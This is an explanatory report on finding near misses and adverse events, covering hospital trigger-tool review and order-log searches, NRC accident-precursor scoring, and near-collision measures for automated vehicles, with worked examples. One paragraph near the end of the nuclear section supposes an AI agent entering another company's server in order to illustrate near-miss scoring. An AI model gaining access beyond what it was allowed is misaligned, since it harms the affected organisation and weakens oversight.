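In hospitals, an adverse event is an injury that medical care caused or contributed to. The most thorough way to find adverse events afterwards is to have doctors or nurses read every page of each patient's record, but few hospitals can spare the staff. In 2003 the Institute for Healthcare Improvement, an independent organisation in Massachusetts, developed the Global Trigger Tool as a quicker alternative.

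The hospital first draws a random sample of records from patients whose stay is over. The sample can be small. *Characterisations of adverse events detected in a university hospital* (Rutberg, Borgstedt Risberg and colleagues, 2014) describes a 650-bed Swedish hospital that drew 20 records a month for four years. *Evaluation of Global trigger tool as a medication safety tool* (Valkonen, Haatainen and colleagues, 2023) describes a team at a Finnish hospital that sampled ten patients at a time and reviewed 834 records in five years.

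Two or three trained reviewers, usually nurses and pharmacists, then look through each record for triggers. A trigger is a clue that something may have gone wrong, such as an abnormal laboratory result, an order to stop a drug or a dose of an antidote. When reviewers find one, they read the surrounding notes to see what happened. A dose of naloxone, which reverses the effects of opioids, might mean that a nurse gave too much morphine, or that the patient arrived after an overdose at home, in which case the hospital did nothing wrong. Finally, a physician confirms or rejects each adverse event the reviewers found.

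Most records with a trigger contain no adverse event. *Assessing the development and implementation of the Global Trigger Tool method* reports that reviewers of 14,706 records from public hospitals in Sicily found at least one trigger in 5,574 records and at least one adverse event in 975. Even if all 975 records contained a trigger, the positive predictive value of a trigger was only about 17 percent (975/5,574). Triggers reduce the amount of reading, but people still have to judge whether an adverse event occurred.

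Those people do not always agree. *Estonian adverse events study for multimorbid patients using Estonian Trigger Tool* cites a review of earlier studies in which reviewers agreed 83 to 94 percent of the time, with an average kappa of 0.65. Kappa corrects for agreement that would arise by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The correction for chance matters because most patients have no adverse event, so two reviewers who usually answered "no" would often agree even without reading the records. A kappa of 0.65 means that the reviewers achieved about two-thirds of the possible agreement beyond that expected by chance.

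### Three methods on the same patients

*'Global Trigger Tool' Shows That Adverse Events In Hospitals May Be Ten Times Greater* (Classen, Resar and colleagues, 2011) compared the tool with two other methods. The researchers drew a random sample of 795 adults who had stayed more than 24 hours in one of three large US teaching hospitals in October 2004. The same six reviewers, two of them physicians, applied the tool to all the records. The researchers then checked each hospital's voluntary reporting system for reports about these patients and ran the Patient Safety Indicators, a US government agency's automated screen of the diagnosis codes that hospitals assign when a patient leaves.

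At one hospital, a separate physician-led team reviewed everything on file about the patients, including bills and earlier medical history. Classen and colleagues used the results as a standard for estimating each method's sensitivity.

| Method | Adverse events found, three hospitals | Share of the 393 found | Sensitivity at one hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global Trigger Tool | 354 | 90.1% | 94.9% |
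| Patient Safety Indicators | 35 | 8.9% | 5.8% |
| Voluntary reports | 4 | 1.0% | 0% |

(The sensitivity figures are for patients with at least one adverse event, so they are not directly comparable with the shares.)

The "ten times" in the title fits the comparison with the Patient Safety Indicators (354/35 ≈ 10). The tool found almost 90 times as many events as voluntary reports did. At the hospital with the extra review, the tool found 161 adverse events and staff had reported none.

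Classen and colleagues also tried a broader set of diagnosis codes at that hospital. Its sensitivity was much higher, at 46.6 percent, but it flagged about one in ten patients who had not been injured, compared with 1.5 percent for the Patient Safety Indicators.

The counts add up to exactly 393, which is odd because one would expect two methods to find the same event now and then. The article does not say whether the methods found no events in common or the researchers credited each shared event to a single method. If there was no overlap, all four reported events were injuries that the tool missed, and it also missed the four deaths, out of eight, that appear under the Patient Safety Indicators. This is possible because one method may miss an event that another identifies, as *Predictive values of trigger tools for identifying adverse events in hospitalized patients* notes.

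Classen and colleagues graded events on a medication-error scale that runs from A to I, and included only grades E to I, in which the patient is injured or dies. This excluded near misses, such as a wrong drug that a nurse caught in time, so the 1 percent does not measure how many near misses the staff reported.

The comparison is also somewhat unfair to voluntary reports. Classen and colleagues counted injuries without judging whether they were preventable, because they believed that all adverse events might ultimately be. Their count can therefore include a bad reaction to a correctly prescribed drug, which staff might treat and record without seeing any reason to fill in an incident form. The Institute for Healthcare Improvement, which developed the tool, partly funded the study, and all the authors had some affiliation with the institute.

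Other studies also found that staff reported few injuries, though the rates were slightly higher. The review cited in the Estonian study put voluntary reports at about 4 percent of what trigger-based review finds. The National Quality Forum is a US body that endorses measures of health care quality. Its 2020 evaluation, *Measure Worksheet*, cites a federal study in which staff had reported 8 of 120 adverse events, or 7 percent.

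The tool's results vary far more between places. Classen and colleagues found adverse events in 33.2 percent of admissions, while the Sicilian teams found them in 6.6 percent. The American hospitals treated unusually complex cases, but this seems unlikely to explain a fivefold difference. Sicilian staff may have written less in the records, or the 71 Sicilian review teams may have been stricter about what counted as harm. Record review, like reporting, depends on staff to write things down. Classen and colleagues acknowledge that researchers who watch care directly find more adverse events than those who read about it later.

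### The retract-and-reorder rule

Suppose a doctor means to order potassium for Mr Brown but has Mr Allen's record open. She places the order at 14:02, notices the wrong name and cancels at 14:03, and orders the potassium for Mr Brown at 14:04. Mr Allen never receives it, so a record review using the Global Trigger Tool would find no injury. The doctor has other patients waiting and probably won't fill in an incident form, but the hospital's computer has logged all three actions.

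Adelman, Kalkut and colleagues (2013), in *Understanding and preventing wrong-patient electronic orders*, used a screening rule at Montefiore Medical Center in New York. The rule flags an order if the clinician who placed it cancels it within ten minutes and then places the same order for a different patient within the next ten minutes.

The rule finds near misses that somebody recognised at the time but did not report. The doctor cancelled the order because she saw, after about a minute, that it was wrong. In most of the radar encounters near Washington, nobody recognised the near miss at the time.

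To test the rule, the researchers ran it from May to August 2010 and contacted the clinicians within hours of each flagged event. Of 223 events, the interviews confirmed 170 as wrong-patient orders and the other 53 were false alarms:

positive predictive value = 170 / (170 + 53) = 76.2 percent

With a sample of this size, the 95 percent confidence interval is 70.6 to 81.9 percent. NQF reports that later studies in other hospital systems found values of up to 81.2 percent.

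False alarms can arise by coincidence. *A framework for developing, validating, and utilizing automated measures of order errors* (Spector, Grauer and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a clinician who cancels a duplicate order and then happens to order the same thing for another patient. This leaves the same log as a wrong-patient order, so only the clinician can tell which happened.

Validating a log search therefore depended on what people said, and they might have been reluctant to admit a mistake. To make admitting one easier, Spector's team, which includes Adelman, now has interviewers phone within six hours and ask open questions about what happened, without asking anyone to confess to an error. Two clinicians then classify each event independently and count it as a false alarm if they are unsure, so the positive predictive value is more likely to be too low than too high.

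Adelman and colleagues next applied the rule to all the orders placed at four hospitals in 2009, and estimated that 5,246 had been for the wrong patient. The estimate implies that the rule flagged about 6,885 events:

6,885 × 0.762 ≈ 5,246

The confidence interval for the positive predictive value gives a range of about 4,900 to 5,600 real errors, assuming that false alarms were as common in 2009 as in the summer of 2010, when the researchers did the interviews. NQF gives the rate as 58 wrong-patient orders per 100,000 orders, which corresponds to about nine million orders in total. About one clinician in six placed an order for the wrong patient in 2009, and one hospital patient in 37 had somebody else's order on their record.

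Voluntary reports had suggested a much smaller problem. NQF cites an analysis of medication errors reported in 2003, in which 120 institutions averaged nine wrong-patient orders each over seven months. That is about 15 a year, compared with about 1,300 a year at each of the four New York hospitals. The hospitals and years differ, and the New York figure covers all kinds of orders, including laboratory tests and scans, but these differences can hardly explain a more than 80-fold gap.

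The interviews also changed the explanation for the errors. Researchers who ran focus groups and surveys in the early days of electronic ordering had concluded that clinicians were clicking on the name next to the right one in a list. According to Spector and colleagues, only 10.6 percent of the errors were attributed to this in the Montefiore interviews, and 80.6 percent to interruptions. Doctors surveyed months later have to guess what usually goes wrong, but a doctor called the same afternoon may still remember that a nurse came in with a question. The log could not have shown why the errors happened, but the researchers used it to decide whom to call and when.

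### Testing safeguards on near misses

Near misses are common enough for researchers to use them in randomised trials, which would take much longer if they had to wait for injuries. From December 2010 to June 2011, Adelman and colleagues tested two on-screen checks on 4,028 clinicians, who had 901,776 ordering sessions. *One catastrophic error led to a career* (2023), published by the Joint Commission, the main accreditor of US hospitals, describes both checks. One displayed the patient's identifying details when the clinician began an order, which the clinician could dismiss with a single click. The other required the clinician to type in the patient's initials, gender and age.

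| Check | Odds of a flagged event compared with no check | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Display and one click | 0.84 | 0.72 to 0.98 |
| Typing in the details | 0.60 | 0.50 to 0.71 |

Flagged events are so rare that their odds are almost the same as their probability. For every 100 flagged events without a check, there would be about 84 with the display and about 60 with the typing.

The effect on real errors may have been larger. About 24 of every 100 flagged events are false alarms, such as a clinician cancelling a duplicate order, which a check on the patient's identity would not prevent. If the number of false alarms stayed the same, typing in the details cut real errors from 76 to 36, a drop of just over half, and the display cut them to 60, a drop of about a fifth.

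Typing probably works better because the clinician has to find out whose record is open. In a different study of a similar check, clinicians said that having to enter the details made them notice the wrong patient before any warning appeared. *Automated search methods for identifying wrong patient order entry* (Garrod, Fox and Rutter, 2023) mentions this in its review of 15 American studies.

Hospitals have since used the rule to test other safeguards. A US government guide, based on expert opinion, had recommended that clinicians have only one patient's record open at a time. Adelman, Applebaum and colleagues (2019), in *Effect of Restriction of the Number of Concurrently Open Records*, randomly assigned 3,356 clinicians to a limit of one record or four, and found that the limit of one did not reduce wrong-patient orders. Rzewnicki, Kanvinde and colleagues (2024), in *Association of patient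 photographs and reduced retract-and-reorder events*, found that the odds of a flagged event in a children's hospital system were 40 percent lower when the record included the patient's photograph. The study was not randomised, so the patients with photographs may have differed in other ways.

The rule has also changed practice for newborns, who were often recorded under names such as "Babyboy" until their parents named them. Wrong-patient orders in intensive care fell after a hospital began to include the mother's first name, as in "Judysboy". Since 2019 the Joint Commission has required hospitals to identify newborns distinctly, by name or some other method.

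### Errors that nobody corrected

The rule detects an error only if the order is cancelled. If the doctor in the example had never noticed Mr Allen's name, the log would show an ordinary order for potassium, and the rule would miss it. This case is more dangerous because Mr Allen might receive the drug. Spector and colleagues acknowledge that the rule does not capture errors that reach the patient and cause harm.

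The rule also misses many errors that people correct. A doctor might cancel the order after twelve minutes, or a pharmacist might cancel it instead. Garrod and colleagues describe a study in which pharmacists cancelled nearly half of the mistaken drug orders. In another, the median time from order to cancellation was about 23 minutes, more than twice what the rule allows. These studies covered drug errors of all kinds, and a wrong name may be quicker to spot than a wrong dose. Still, the 5,246 wrong-patient orders counted at Montefiore were probably an underestimate, even for near misses.

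A longer time limit would catch more errors but might also raise more false alarms. Spector and colleagues measured this for a related rule, which looks for drug orders with the wrong frequency, such as twice a day instead of once. With the strictest limits they tried, five minutes to cancel and two to reorder, the rule flagged 5,643 events, and 90 percent of those they checked were real errors. With 30 minutes to cancel and ten to reorder, it flagged more than twice as many, 13,186, and 86 percent were real. The balance will differ for other kinds of error. In an older study of cancelled drug orders in general, with no requirement to reorder, 66 percent of those cancelled within 45 minutes were errors, compared with 55 percent of those cancelled within two hours.

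*Retrospective cohort study of wrong-patient imaging order errors* gives an idea of how many wrong-patient orders reach the patient. It covers 293,039 orders for scans that involve radiation. A log search using the retract-and-reorder rule identified 148 near misses. The researchers also knew, from mandatory or voluntary reports to New York State, of three patients who had received radiation meant for someone else. On these numbers, 3 of 151 wrong-patient orders (2 percent) reached the patient. If only 76.2 percent of the 148 were real near misses, the share rises to 2.6 percent (3 of 116).

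Even this is probably too low. A hospital can report a mistaken scan only if somebody realises the wrong person had it. If the wrong patient went home with a normal result and the doctor ordered another scan for the right patient the next day, neither the rule nor the state's reporting system would include the error.

Comparing hospitals by their flagged events is also risky, because the measure counts only errors that clinicians correct. Suppose two hospitals each have 100 wrong-patient orders a month, and clinicians correct 90 within ten minutes at the first but only 50 at the second, where they are more hurried. The second hospital looks safer because it has fewer flagged events, although it leaves 50 errors uncorrected compared with 10 at the first. The same problem could affect a trial if a safeguard changed how often people noticed their mistakes after placing an order.

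One reviewer who evaluated the rule for NQF raised a similar objection, writing that the rule counts errors that clinicians catch and that it was unclear how these relate to the errors that reach patients. In their submission to NQF, the developers had relied on the common-cause argument, citing a study of 4,031 patient records in which 247 drug injuries and 194 near misses had similar underlying causes. That finding supports using near misses to test, for example, a safeguard against interruptions, but it does not establish that a hospital with fewer flagged events has fewer injuries.

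### What staff can report that records omit

Some near misses leave no useful record. A nurse might take a vial from a drawer, reread the label at the bedside and realise that it is the wrong drug. If she then fetches the right one and gives it on time, the patient's record shows the correct drug at the correct hour. There is no abnormal test or antidote for a trigger reviewer to find, and no cancelled order for the retract-and-reorder rule to detect. If the hospital scans barcodes, the scanner may have logged a mismatch, but only if she scanned the vial before she noticed the mistake.

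The nurse's report could explain that the two vials have similar labels and sit side by side in the drawer, so a pharmacist could move one of them the same day. Without the report, the vials would still be side by side when the next nurse opened the drawer.

Staff can also explain how they caught an error, which the research on log searches provides little information about. Garrod and colleagues looked for evidence on how clinicians notice their own wrong-patient orders and found very little, because most researchers had asked why the error happened, not how it was discovered. Physicians in the studies said they usually saw the mistake when they reviewed the order after signing it. Nurses sometimes noticed that an order did not fit the patient's condition, or that a task they expected was missing from their list. For example, a nurse looking after Mr Brown, the intended patient, might have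 exposed the error by asking where his potassium was.

Hospitals have tried to collect explanations with less effort by having clinicians select a reason when they cancel an order as a mistake. A brief conversation is better because the selected reasons are often wrong. In three studies that Garrod and colleagues reviewed, between 70 and 93 percent of the drug orders cancelled this way were errors. The selected reasons were accurate in 70 percent of cases in one study and 80 percent in another. In the third, clinicians who selected "wrong patient" were right only 48 percent of the time.

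Incident reports can also help researchers decide what to search for. Spector and colleagues analysed 21.4 million orders from 2018 and found that clinicians had cancelled 385,965 within half an hour. Only 11,537 of these fitted the wrong-patient pattern. In another 112,114 cases, the clinician reordered for the same patient with a detail changed, such as the dose. The team uses its hospitals' voluntary reports and published research to judge which of these changes are dangerous enough to warrant a separate search rule. It has so far concentrated on drugs ordered with the wrong dose, frequency or route.

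## Nuclear plants: reported events rescored as accident precursors

US law requires the operators of nuclear plants to report many kinds of failure, and analysts at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) later calculate how likely each one was to end in damage to the reactor core. The same event therefore gets both a report at the time and a reconstruction afterwards. Hospital researchers who counted wrong-patient orders had no comparable way to work out how close each one came to injuring somebody. The NRC started its calculations after the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in March 1979, which began much like an event at another plant eighteen months earlier.

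### The stuck valve of 1977

On 24 September 1977, the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio was half a year old and running at 9 percent power. NRC's *Half-trip of SFRCS Causes RCS Pressure Rise at Davis-Besse 1* describes how a false signal closed a valve and cut off water to one steam generator, which carries heat away from the reactor. Pressure in the cooling system rose, and a relief valve opened. The relief valve's control circuit lacked a relay, and the valve opened and closed nine times before sticking open.

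The operator shut the reactor down by hand, but coolant kept escaping. The water level in the pressurizer, the tank that the valve sits on, rose to its maximum, which could suggest that the system had plenty of water. After about 25 minutes, the operator realised that the valve was open and stopped the leak by closing a second valve.

Mike Derivan was the shift supervisor that day. The introduction to his *TMI Operators Took Actions They Were Trained to Take* describes the event as starting almost exactly like the one at Three Mile Island, where the core was damaged. In both cases the steam generators lost water and a relief valve stayed open after the pressure had fallen.

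People outside the plant knew about the event at Davis-Besse. Joseph Kelly of Babcock & Wilcox, the company that supplied the reactor, later testified that he believed he had heard of it the same day, according to a transcript on the NRC's website. The plant's written report is dated 7 October, 13 days after the event. The plant then installed the missing relay, watched for further false signals and planned extra alarms. These measures made Davis-Besse safer but could not help crews at other plants recognise the same leak.

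In 1978, a committee reviewing the first major study of reactor risk recommended that analysts use the study's methods to examine precursors. According to the NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024), the agency's own inquiry into Three Mile Island then concluded that the NRC and the industry had to evaluate operating experience systematically across all plants. This suggests that neither had been doing so. The Accident Sequence Precursor programme began in the summer of 1979 and published its first results in June 1982, almost five years after the valve stuck at Davis-Besse.

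### What operators must report

An operator who declares an emergency must notify the NRC immediately, and within an hour at most, according to the eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations. The NRC also sets deadlines of one, four or eight hours for reporting non-emergency events. It requires prompt notice in case it has to act to protect the public or respond to public concern.

A written report follows within 60 days of the event's discovery, and the requirement generally covers events from the three years before discovery. eCFR's *Licensee event report system* requires the operator to describe what happened, how staff discovered each failure, the causes if known, and which other equipment could have done the same job. Analysts need that last item to work out how much protection was left.

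The rules exempt some failures from reporting. For example, an operator generally does not have to report a broken pump as a threat to a safety function if another pump in the same system was available. The exemption reduces the number of reports, but Tamuz notes that redundant layers of protection can obscure signs of danger.

*Nuclear Accident Precursor Assessment* (Sattison, 2004) describes compliance with reporting requirements as "virtually absolute", because the NRC has permanent inspectors at each plant and the penalties are severe. This is a great advantage over aviation and hospitals, which rely largely on voluntary reports. But the advantage is limited to failures that somebody at the plant has noticed, since inspectors cannot penalise an operator for not reporting the others.

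A case outside the power industry shows how much prompt reporting matters. The NRC received no immediate notification of a fiscal 2024 event at a medical imaging company in Massachusetts, and a contractor did not identify it as a possible "abnormal occurrence", the category that the NRC reports to Congress, until January 2026.

### How analysts calculate the probability of core damage

The calculation uses an event tree. An analyst starts with something that goes wrong, such as a loss of power from the grid, and adds a branching point for each safeguard, which can work or fail. Every path through the tree ends with the core safe or damaged. The analyst multiplies the probabilities along each path to get the probability of that path, then adds up the probabilities of the paths that end in damage.

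To score a real event, the analyst treats the failures that occurred as certain and gives the remaining safeguards their usual probabilities of failure. The result is the conditional core damage probability, the probability of core damage given what went wrong.

Suppose a storm cuts a plant off from the grid and the first of its two emergency generators fails to start. Two independent safeguards remain, the second generator, which fails once in 100 attempts, and a steam-driven pump, which fails 5 times in 100. The core is damaged only if both fail:

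P(core damage | event) = 1 × 1 × 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.0005

The first two factors, the storm and the failed generator, are now certain. The result is one chance in 2,000. If the first generator had still been working, with the same 0.01 chance of failing as the second, the result would have been 100 times lower, at one chance in 200,000.

In this story the second generator started, but the analyst still gives it a 1 percent chance of failing. Otherwise every event that ended well would score zero, which would be a form of outcome bias.

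Sometimes equipment is broken for weeks and nothing calls on it. The NRC then calculates how much the fault raised the probability of core damage while it lasted. In simplified form:

increase = (yearly risk with the fault − normal yearly risk) × years the fault lasted

If a broken generator raises the yearly risk from 2 × 10⁻⁵ to 6 × 10⁻⁵ and stays broken for three months, the increase is 4 × 10⁻⁵ × 0.25, or one in 100,000. If staff find the fault after nine days, the increase is about one in a million. The period starts when the equipment could no longer work, even if nobody knew, so the longer a fault goes unnoticed, the higher the score.

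An event or condition normally counts as a precursor if its score is at least one in a million (10⁻⁶). The NRC calls it an important precursor at 10⁻⁴ or higher and a significant precursor at 10⁻³ or higher, and reports the significant ones to Congress. The storm in the example scores half the threshold for a significant precursor, so it would be an important one.

Real scores cover a wide range:

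| Plant and year | What happened | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Browns Ferry 1, 1975 | An engineer looking for air leaks with a candle started a fire that disabled safety systems | 0.4 |
| Rancho Seco, 1978 | Faulty instruments hid the steam generators' need for water | 0.3 |
| Kewaunee, 1975 | Resin beads clogged the strainers of the emergency feedwater pumps | 0.03 |
| Davis-Besse, 2002 | Leaking nozzles, a degraded reactor vessel head and weaknesses in emergency cooling | 0.006 |
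| Davis-Besse, 1977 | A relief valve stuck open | 0.001 |
| South Texas 1, 2024 | The plant lost outside power | 0.000004 |

The 1977 event at Davis-Besse, with a score of 0.001, only just qualifies as significant, although a very similar event damaged the core at Three Mile Island. That accident alone does not prove that the score was too low. But the original analysis assumed that the leak would lead to core damage only if the crew failed to close the second valve. The Davis-Besse crew took about 25 minutes to realise that they should close it, so the chance of another crew failing to do so may have been higher than the score implies.

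### Recent counts

A contractor, Idaho National Laboratory, first screens the operators' written reports. It selects events such as shutdowns with complications, losses of outside power and safety system failures, and any others that an experienced reviewer thinks could have led to core damage.

The *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (Hunter, 2025) gives the results for 165 reports issued in 2024. The first screening removed 141. Analysts studied the other 24 and confirmed eight, so the first screening had a positive predictive value of one in three. Those eight reports produced nine precursors, because a faulty generator at Susquehanna counted once for each of the plant's two reactors.

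An inspection identified a tenth precursor. An emergency generator at Waterford in Louisiana had failed a test after being unfit for use for 94 days, but the operator had issued no event report, possibly because of the exemption for single failures. Hunter's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2023 Annual Report* (2024) lists slightly fewer reports for that year, 138, of which analysts studied 19.

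The whole process can now take a few months. On 13 May 2024 an operator at Watts Bar 2 in Tennessee closed the wrong valve and disabled one of two cooling systems while the other was out for maintenance. Both systems were unavailable for only four minutes before the operator reopened the valve. The plant's report is dated 11 July, 59 days after the event. The analysts finished on 20 August and accepted the inspectors' rating of very low safety significance.

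The analysts do not rely entirely on inspectors' ratings, because inspectors score only events they can trace to a failing by the operator. When an emergency generator failed at the Sequoyah plant in Tennessee in 2023, the NRC decided that no such failing had caused it, so the event received no final inspection score. The precursor programme analysed it anyway and calculated scores of 1 × 10⁻⁵ for one reactor and 5 × 10⁻⁶ for the other. About half of the precursors from 2015 to 2024 came from the programme's own analyses. The inspectors' focus on failings resembles that of the FAA reviewers who looked mainly for broken rules and decided that none of the radar alerts near Reagan National was a near midair collision.

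There were 74 precursors in those ten years, the lowest total for any decade of the programme. But the count is a poor measure of overall risk, because two losses of outside power made up about 65 percent of the risk from all 74. One more event of that size would add more risk than dozens of small ones.

### The corrosion found in 2002

The NRC's list of significant precursors, published in 2024, has no entry after February 2002. According to a notice in the Federal Register (2026), no event at a commercial nuclear plant in fiscal 2025 met the criteria for an abnormal occurrence, which include significant precursors.

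The 2002 entry is for Davis-Besse, which already had six others on the list. Nozzles that hold the control rod mechanisms had cracked and leaked, and the reactor vessel's steel lid, or head, had corroded. Cracking and corrosion take time, so the plant must have been operating with the damage before anyone recognised it. Until then, the operator had no event to report, because the duty to report begins with discovery.

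The analysts scored the damage together with two other weaknesses, discovered on different dates. Debris might have blocked the sump that collects leaking water for reuse, and the high-pressure pumps might have failed while recirculating that water. If the head had given way, the plant would have needed both the sump and the pumps to keep the core cool. The combined score was 0.006, or about one in 170.

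The calculation showed how serious the condition was, but someone had to inspect the metal to find the corrosion. Once the separate faults were known, the analysts could recognise a danger that was harder to see from any one of them.

Analysts now routinely look for such combinations of equipment failures and maintenance outages. Suppose a generator fails its monthly test and could not have worked since the previous test. If the other generator was out for maintenance for five days of that month, the plant had no working generator on those days. Nobody may have realised this at the time, because the staff believed the first generator worked. An analyst can find the overlap afterwards by comparing records.

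### Objections to the scores

Multiplying the failure probabilities is correct only if the safeguards fail independently. In the storm example, suppose the second generator and the steam-driven pump share a weakness, so that the pump fails 20 percent of the time when the generator fails. The probability of core damage becomes 0.01 × 0.2 = 0.002, which is four times the original figure and high enough for the event to count as a significant precursor.

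Shared weaknesses are common in the NRC's list. At Kewaunee, resin beads from one leak clogged the strainers of all three pumps, two driven by motors and one by steam. If each pump had an independent one percent chance of failing, all three would fail together once in a million attempts. At Turkey Point in Florida in 1974, two of three emergency pumps failed to start because somebody had overtightened their packing.

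The programme's analysts use these events to improve how the models treat common causes, and they search other reports for equipment that was out of service at the same time. But they search back a year at most, and operators often do not have to report the failure of one pump among several. Analysts partly make up for this by reading inspection reports and talking to the NRC's regional risk specialists.

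The models can also leave out paths to an accident. The first event trees covered only four starting events: a loss of the main feedwater, a loss of outside power, a small leak of coolant and a break in a steam line. Analysts had to draw new trees for anything else. Sattison reports that in 1990 they identified 28 precursors and set aside another 53 potentially significant events that were impractical to analyse or lacked enough information, but by 1997 they set none aside.

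Some of the NRC's plant models did not include earthquakes until December 2017 or high winds until 2020. Most still leave out fires and floods inside the plant, even though a fire at Browns Ferry produced one of the highest scores on record. Analysts estimate the effect of these hazards from the operator's own studies and other information, often without calculating an exact figure. Sattison argues that a noteworthy event that does not fit the model suggests the model may be inadequate, so even an unscored event can be useful.

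Another objection is that the scores depend on the model as well as the event. Sattison reports that the precursors of 1969 to 1979 implied 2.3 × 10⁻³ severe core accidents per reactor per year, compared with 1.6 × 10⁻⁴ for 1980 and 1981. For 100 reactors, that would be about one accident every four years in the first period and one every 60 years in the second. He attributes the drop to more reliable systems, added protection and fewer linked failures. But he considers it inappropriate to draw an overall trend from the programme's reports, because the selection rules and models changed so often. Analysts did not finish analysing the events of 1982 and 1983 until 1997, and they used the methods they had applied to the events of 1993.

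Precursor counts also depend on the threshold, so comparing plants by their counts can miss the riskier event. For an event that shuts down a reactor, the NRC may raise the threshold above one in a million, to the risk that the same plant would face from an unrecoverable loss of feedwater or of its normal means of removing heat. In March 2024 a transformer fire at Waterford scored 6 × 10⁻⁶, but the threshold there was 1.8 × 10⁻⁵, so the fire did not count. The loss of power at South Texas that July did count, although its score was lower, at 4 × 10⁻⁶.

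To limit errors, the NRC has a second analyst and a manager check every evaluation, and it gives the operator 30 days to comment on a precursor. Analysts also vary uncertain assumptions where they can to see how much the result changes, and they publish the detailed analyses. These steps help catch mistakes in a particular calculation, but reviewers who use the same model may all overlook an accident path that the model leaves out.

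### What the calculation requires

When the programme began, the law already required operators to report failures, and the first major study of reactor risk, completed in 1975, had traced how failures could combine to damage a core. But Sattison writes that few plants had risk models detailed enough to assess individual events, so the first scores came from generic trees.

He concludes that a precursor programme needs risk assessment mature enough that people are confident they have identified the possible accident sequences. The models should then need changes only to fit a particular facility. He also asks for stable reporting and selection rules, access to the people who supplied the data, and incentives to take part.

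According to Sidhu and colleagues, there is no widely adopted system for tracking near misses in AI. Better reporting alone would not make the same calculation possible. In the storm example, the analyst knew which two safeguards remained and how often each one failed. Someone scoring an AI agent's entry into another company's server would need to know which safeguards remained between that entry and the harm in question, and how often each one failed.

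## Automated vehicles: near-collisions found in sensor logs

An automated vehicle logs its own position and speed and those of the vehicles and people its sensors detect. Engineers can use these logs afterwards to measure how close the vehicle came to hitting something. But US regulators mostly require companies to report crashes, so few of these measurements become public. In 2025, Waymo's driverless taxis repeatedly drove past stopped school buses without hitting anyone. The public learned of this mainly from a television station and a school district.

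### Measuring a near-collision

Time to collision is how long two road users would take to collide if neither changed speed or direction:

time to collision = gap / closing speed

Suppose a taxi is 20 metres behind a van and driving 10 metres per second faster. The time to collision is 20/10, or 2 seconds.

Required deceleration is how hard the taxi must brake to avoid the van if the van keeps its speed:

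required deceleration = closing speed² / (2 × gap)

The taxi's required deceleration is 10² / (2 × 20), or 2.5 m/s², which is firm but ordinary braking. The formula applies only if the taxi brakes at once. If it takes a second to react, the gap shrinks to 10 metres and the required deceleration doubles to 5 m/s².

Post-encroachment time is more useful where paths cross. It is the time between one road user leaving a spot and another arriving there. If a cyclist clears the middle of a junction 1.2 seconds before a car reaches it, the post-encroachment time is 1.2 seconds. It is calculated from what both road users actually did, so it needs no prediction. But it can't be calculated if the car stops just short of the cyclist, because the car never reaches the spot.

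The count of near-collisions depends on the measure and the threshold, as four invented encounters illustrate:

| Encounter | Gap | Closing speed | Time to collision | Required deceleration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi behind a slower van | 20 m | 10 m/s | 2.0 s | 2.5 m/s² |
| Car nearing stopped traffic on a fast road | 40 m | 20 m/s | 2.0 s | 5.0 m/s² |
| Car creeping forward in a queue | 5 m | 4 m/s | 1.25 s | 1.6 m/s² |
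| Car behind a lorry that has just cut in | 12 m | 10 m/s | 1.2 s | 4.2 m/s² |

A screening rule that flags any time to collision under 1.5 seconds finds two of the four events, the queue and the lorry. Raising the limit to 2.5 seconds flags all four. A rule that flags any required deceleration above 4 m/s² also finds two, the fast road and the lorry. Requiring an event to meet both this braking limit and the 1.5-second limit leaves only the lorry. The same driving therefore produces between one and four near-collisions, depending on the rule.

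Some dangerous driving has no defined time to collision. A car following three metres behind another on a motorway at the same speed has a closing speed of zero, so a search for short times to collision would not flag it until the car in front braked.

### Near-crashes as predictors of crashes

Much of the research on near-collisions in recorded driving builds on the 100-Car Naturalistic Driving Study. In the early 2000s, researchers at the Virginia Tech Transportation Institute fitted cameras and sensors to about 100 cars in the Washington area and recorded ordinary driving for about a year. Software searched the recordings for signs such as hard braking or a short time to collision. Analysts then watched the video and classed each real event as a crash, a near-crash or a lesser incident. An event counted as a near-crash only if it required a rapid manoeuvre to avoid a collision.

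Researchers disagree about whether near-crashes predict crashes. Crashes are too rare to study in a hundred cars, so some researchers study near-crashes instead, arguing that drivers and places with many near-crashes also tend to have more crashes. Critics reply that in a near-crash somebody reacted in time, whereas in many crashes nobody reacted. Most crashes in a study of this size are minor, so even a close match with near-crashes would reveal little about fatal crashes. The mining studies left a similar doubt about whether near misses and accidents share causes.

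Some researchers instead use extreme value statistics, a method that hydrologists use to estimate how often a river will rise higher than anyone has yet recorded. They might note the shortest time to collision at a junction each day, fit a curve to these daily minimums, and calculate how often the minimum would reach zero, which means a collision. In one simple version:

P(collision in a day) ≈ e^(−m/s)

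Here *m* is the typical daily minimum and *s* describes how much the minimums vary from day to day. If *m* is 2 seconds and *s* is 0.25 seconds, the probability is e⁻⁸, or about 0.00034, which means one collision every eight years. If *s* is 0.2 seconds instead, the probability is e⁻¹⁰, which means one collision every 60 years. An analyst with a few weeks of recordings could easily misjudge *s* by 0.05 seconds, which is enough to turn one of these forecasts into the other.

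Unlike the NRC's scoring of nuclear precursors, this method does not require a list of safeguards and their failure rates. But it assumes that collisions are the extreme end of the same process that produces near-collisions. If most collisions at the junction involve drivers looking at their phones, and most near-collisions involve attentive drivers who brake late, the estimate from the curve will be wrong.

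### Replaying the log after a takeover

Companies test automated vehicles with a trained operator in the driver's seat, who can take over at any time. A takeover may prevent a collision, but it also means nobody sees what the software would have done. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall, Daniel and colleagues, 2020) describes how Waymo estimated this with counterfactual simulation, which replays an event with one thing changed.

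The engineers gave the driving software the recorded sensor data and the vehicle's position, speed and acceleration just before the takeover. They used the software version that had been running at the time, because later versions had been improved using the same takeovers and would have performed better. The simulation then calculated where the vehicle would have gone over the next few seconds, and the engineers checked whether its path overlapped with the recorded path of any other road user.

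An overlap did not necessarily mean a collision. Schwall and colleagues give the example of a vehicle that slows for a pedestrian who is only standing near a crossing. The operator takes over and speeds up, so the driver behind has no reason to brake. In the replay, the vehicle keeps slowing and the recorded car behind drives through it, though a real driver would probably have braked. In such cases, the engineers replaced the recorded behaviour of the other road user with a model of how people brake or swerve to avoid a collision, and checked again for contact.

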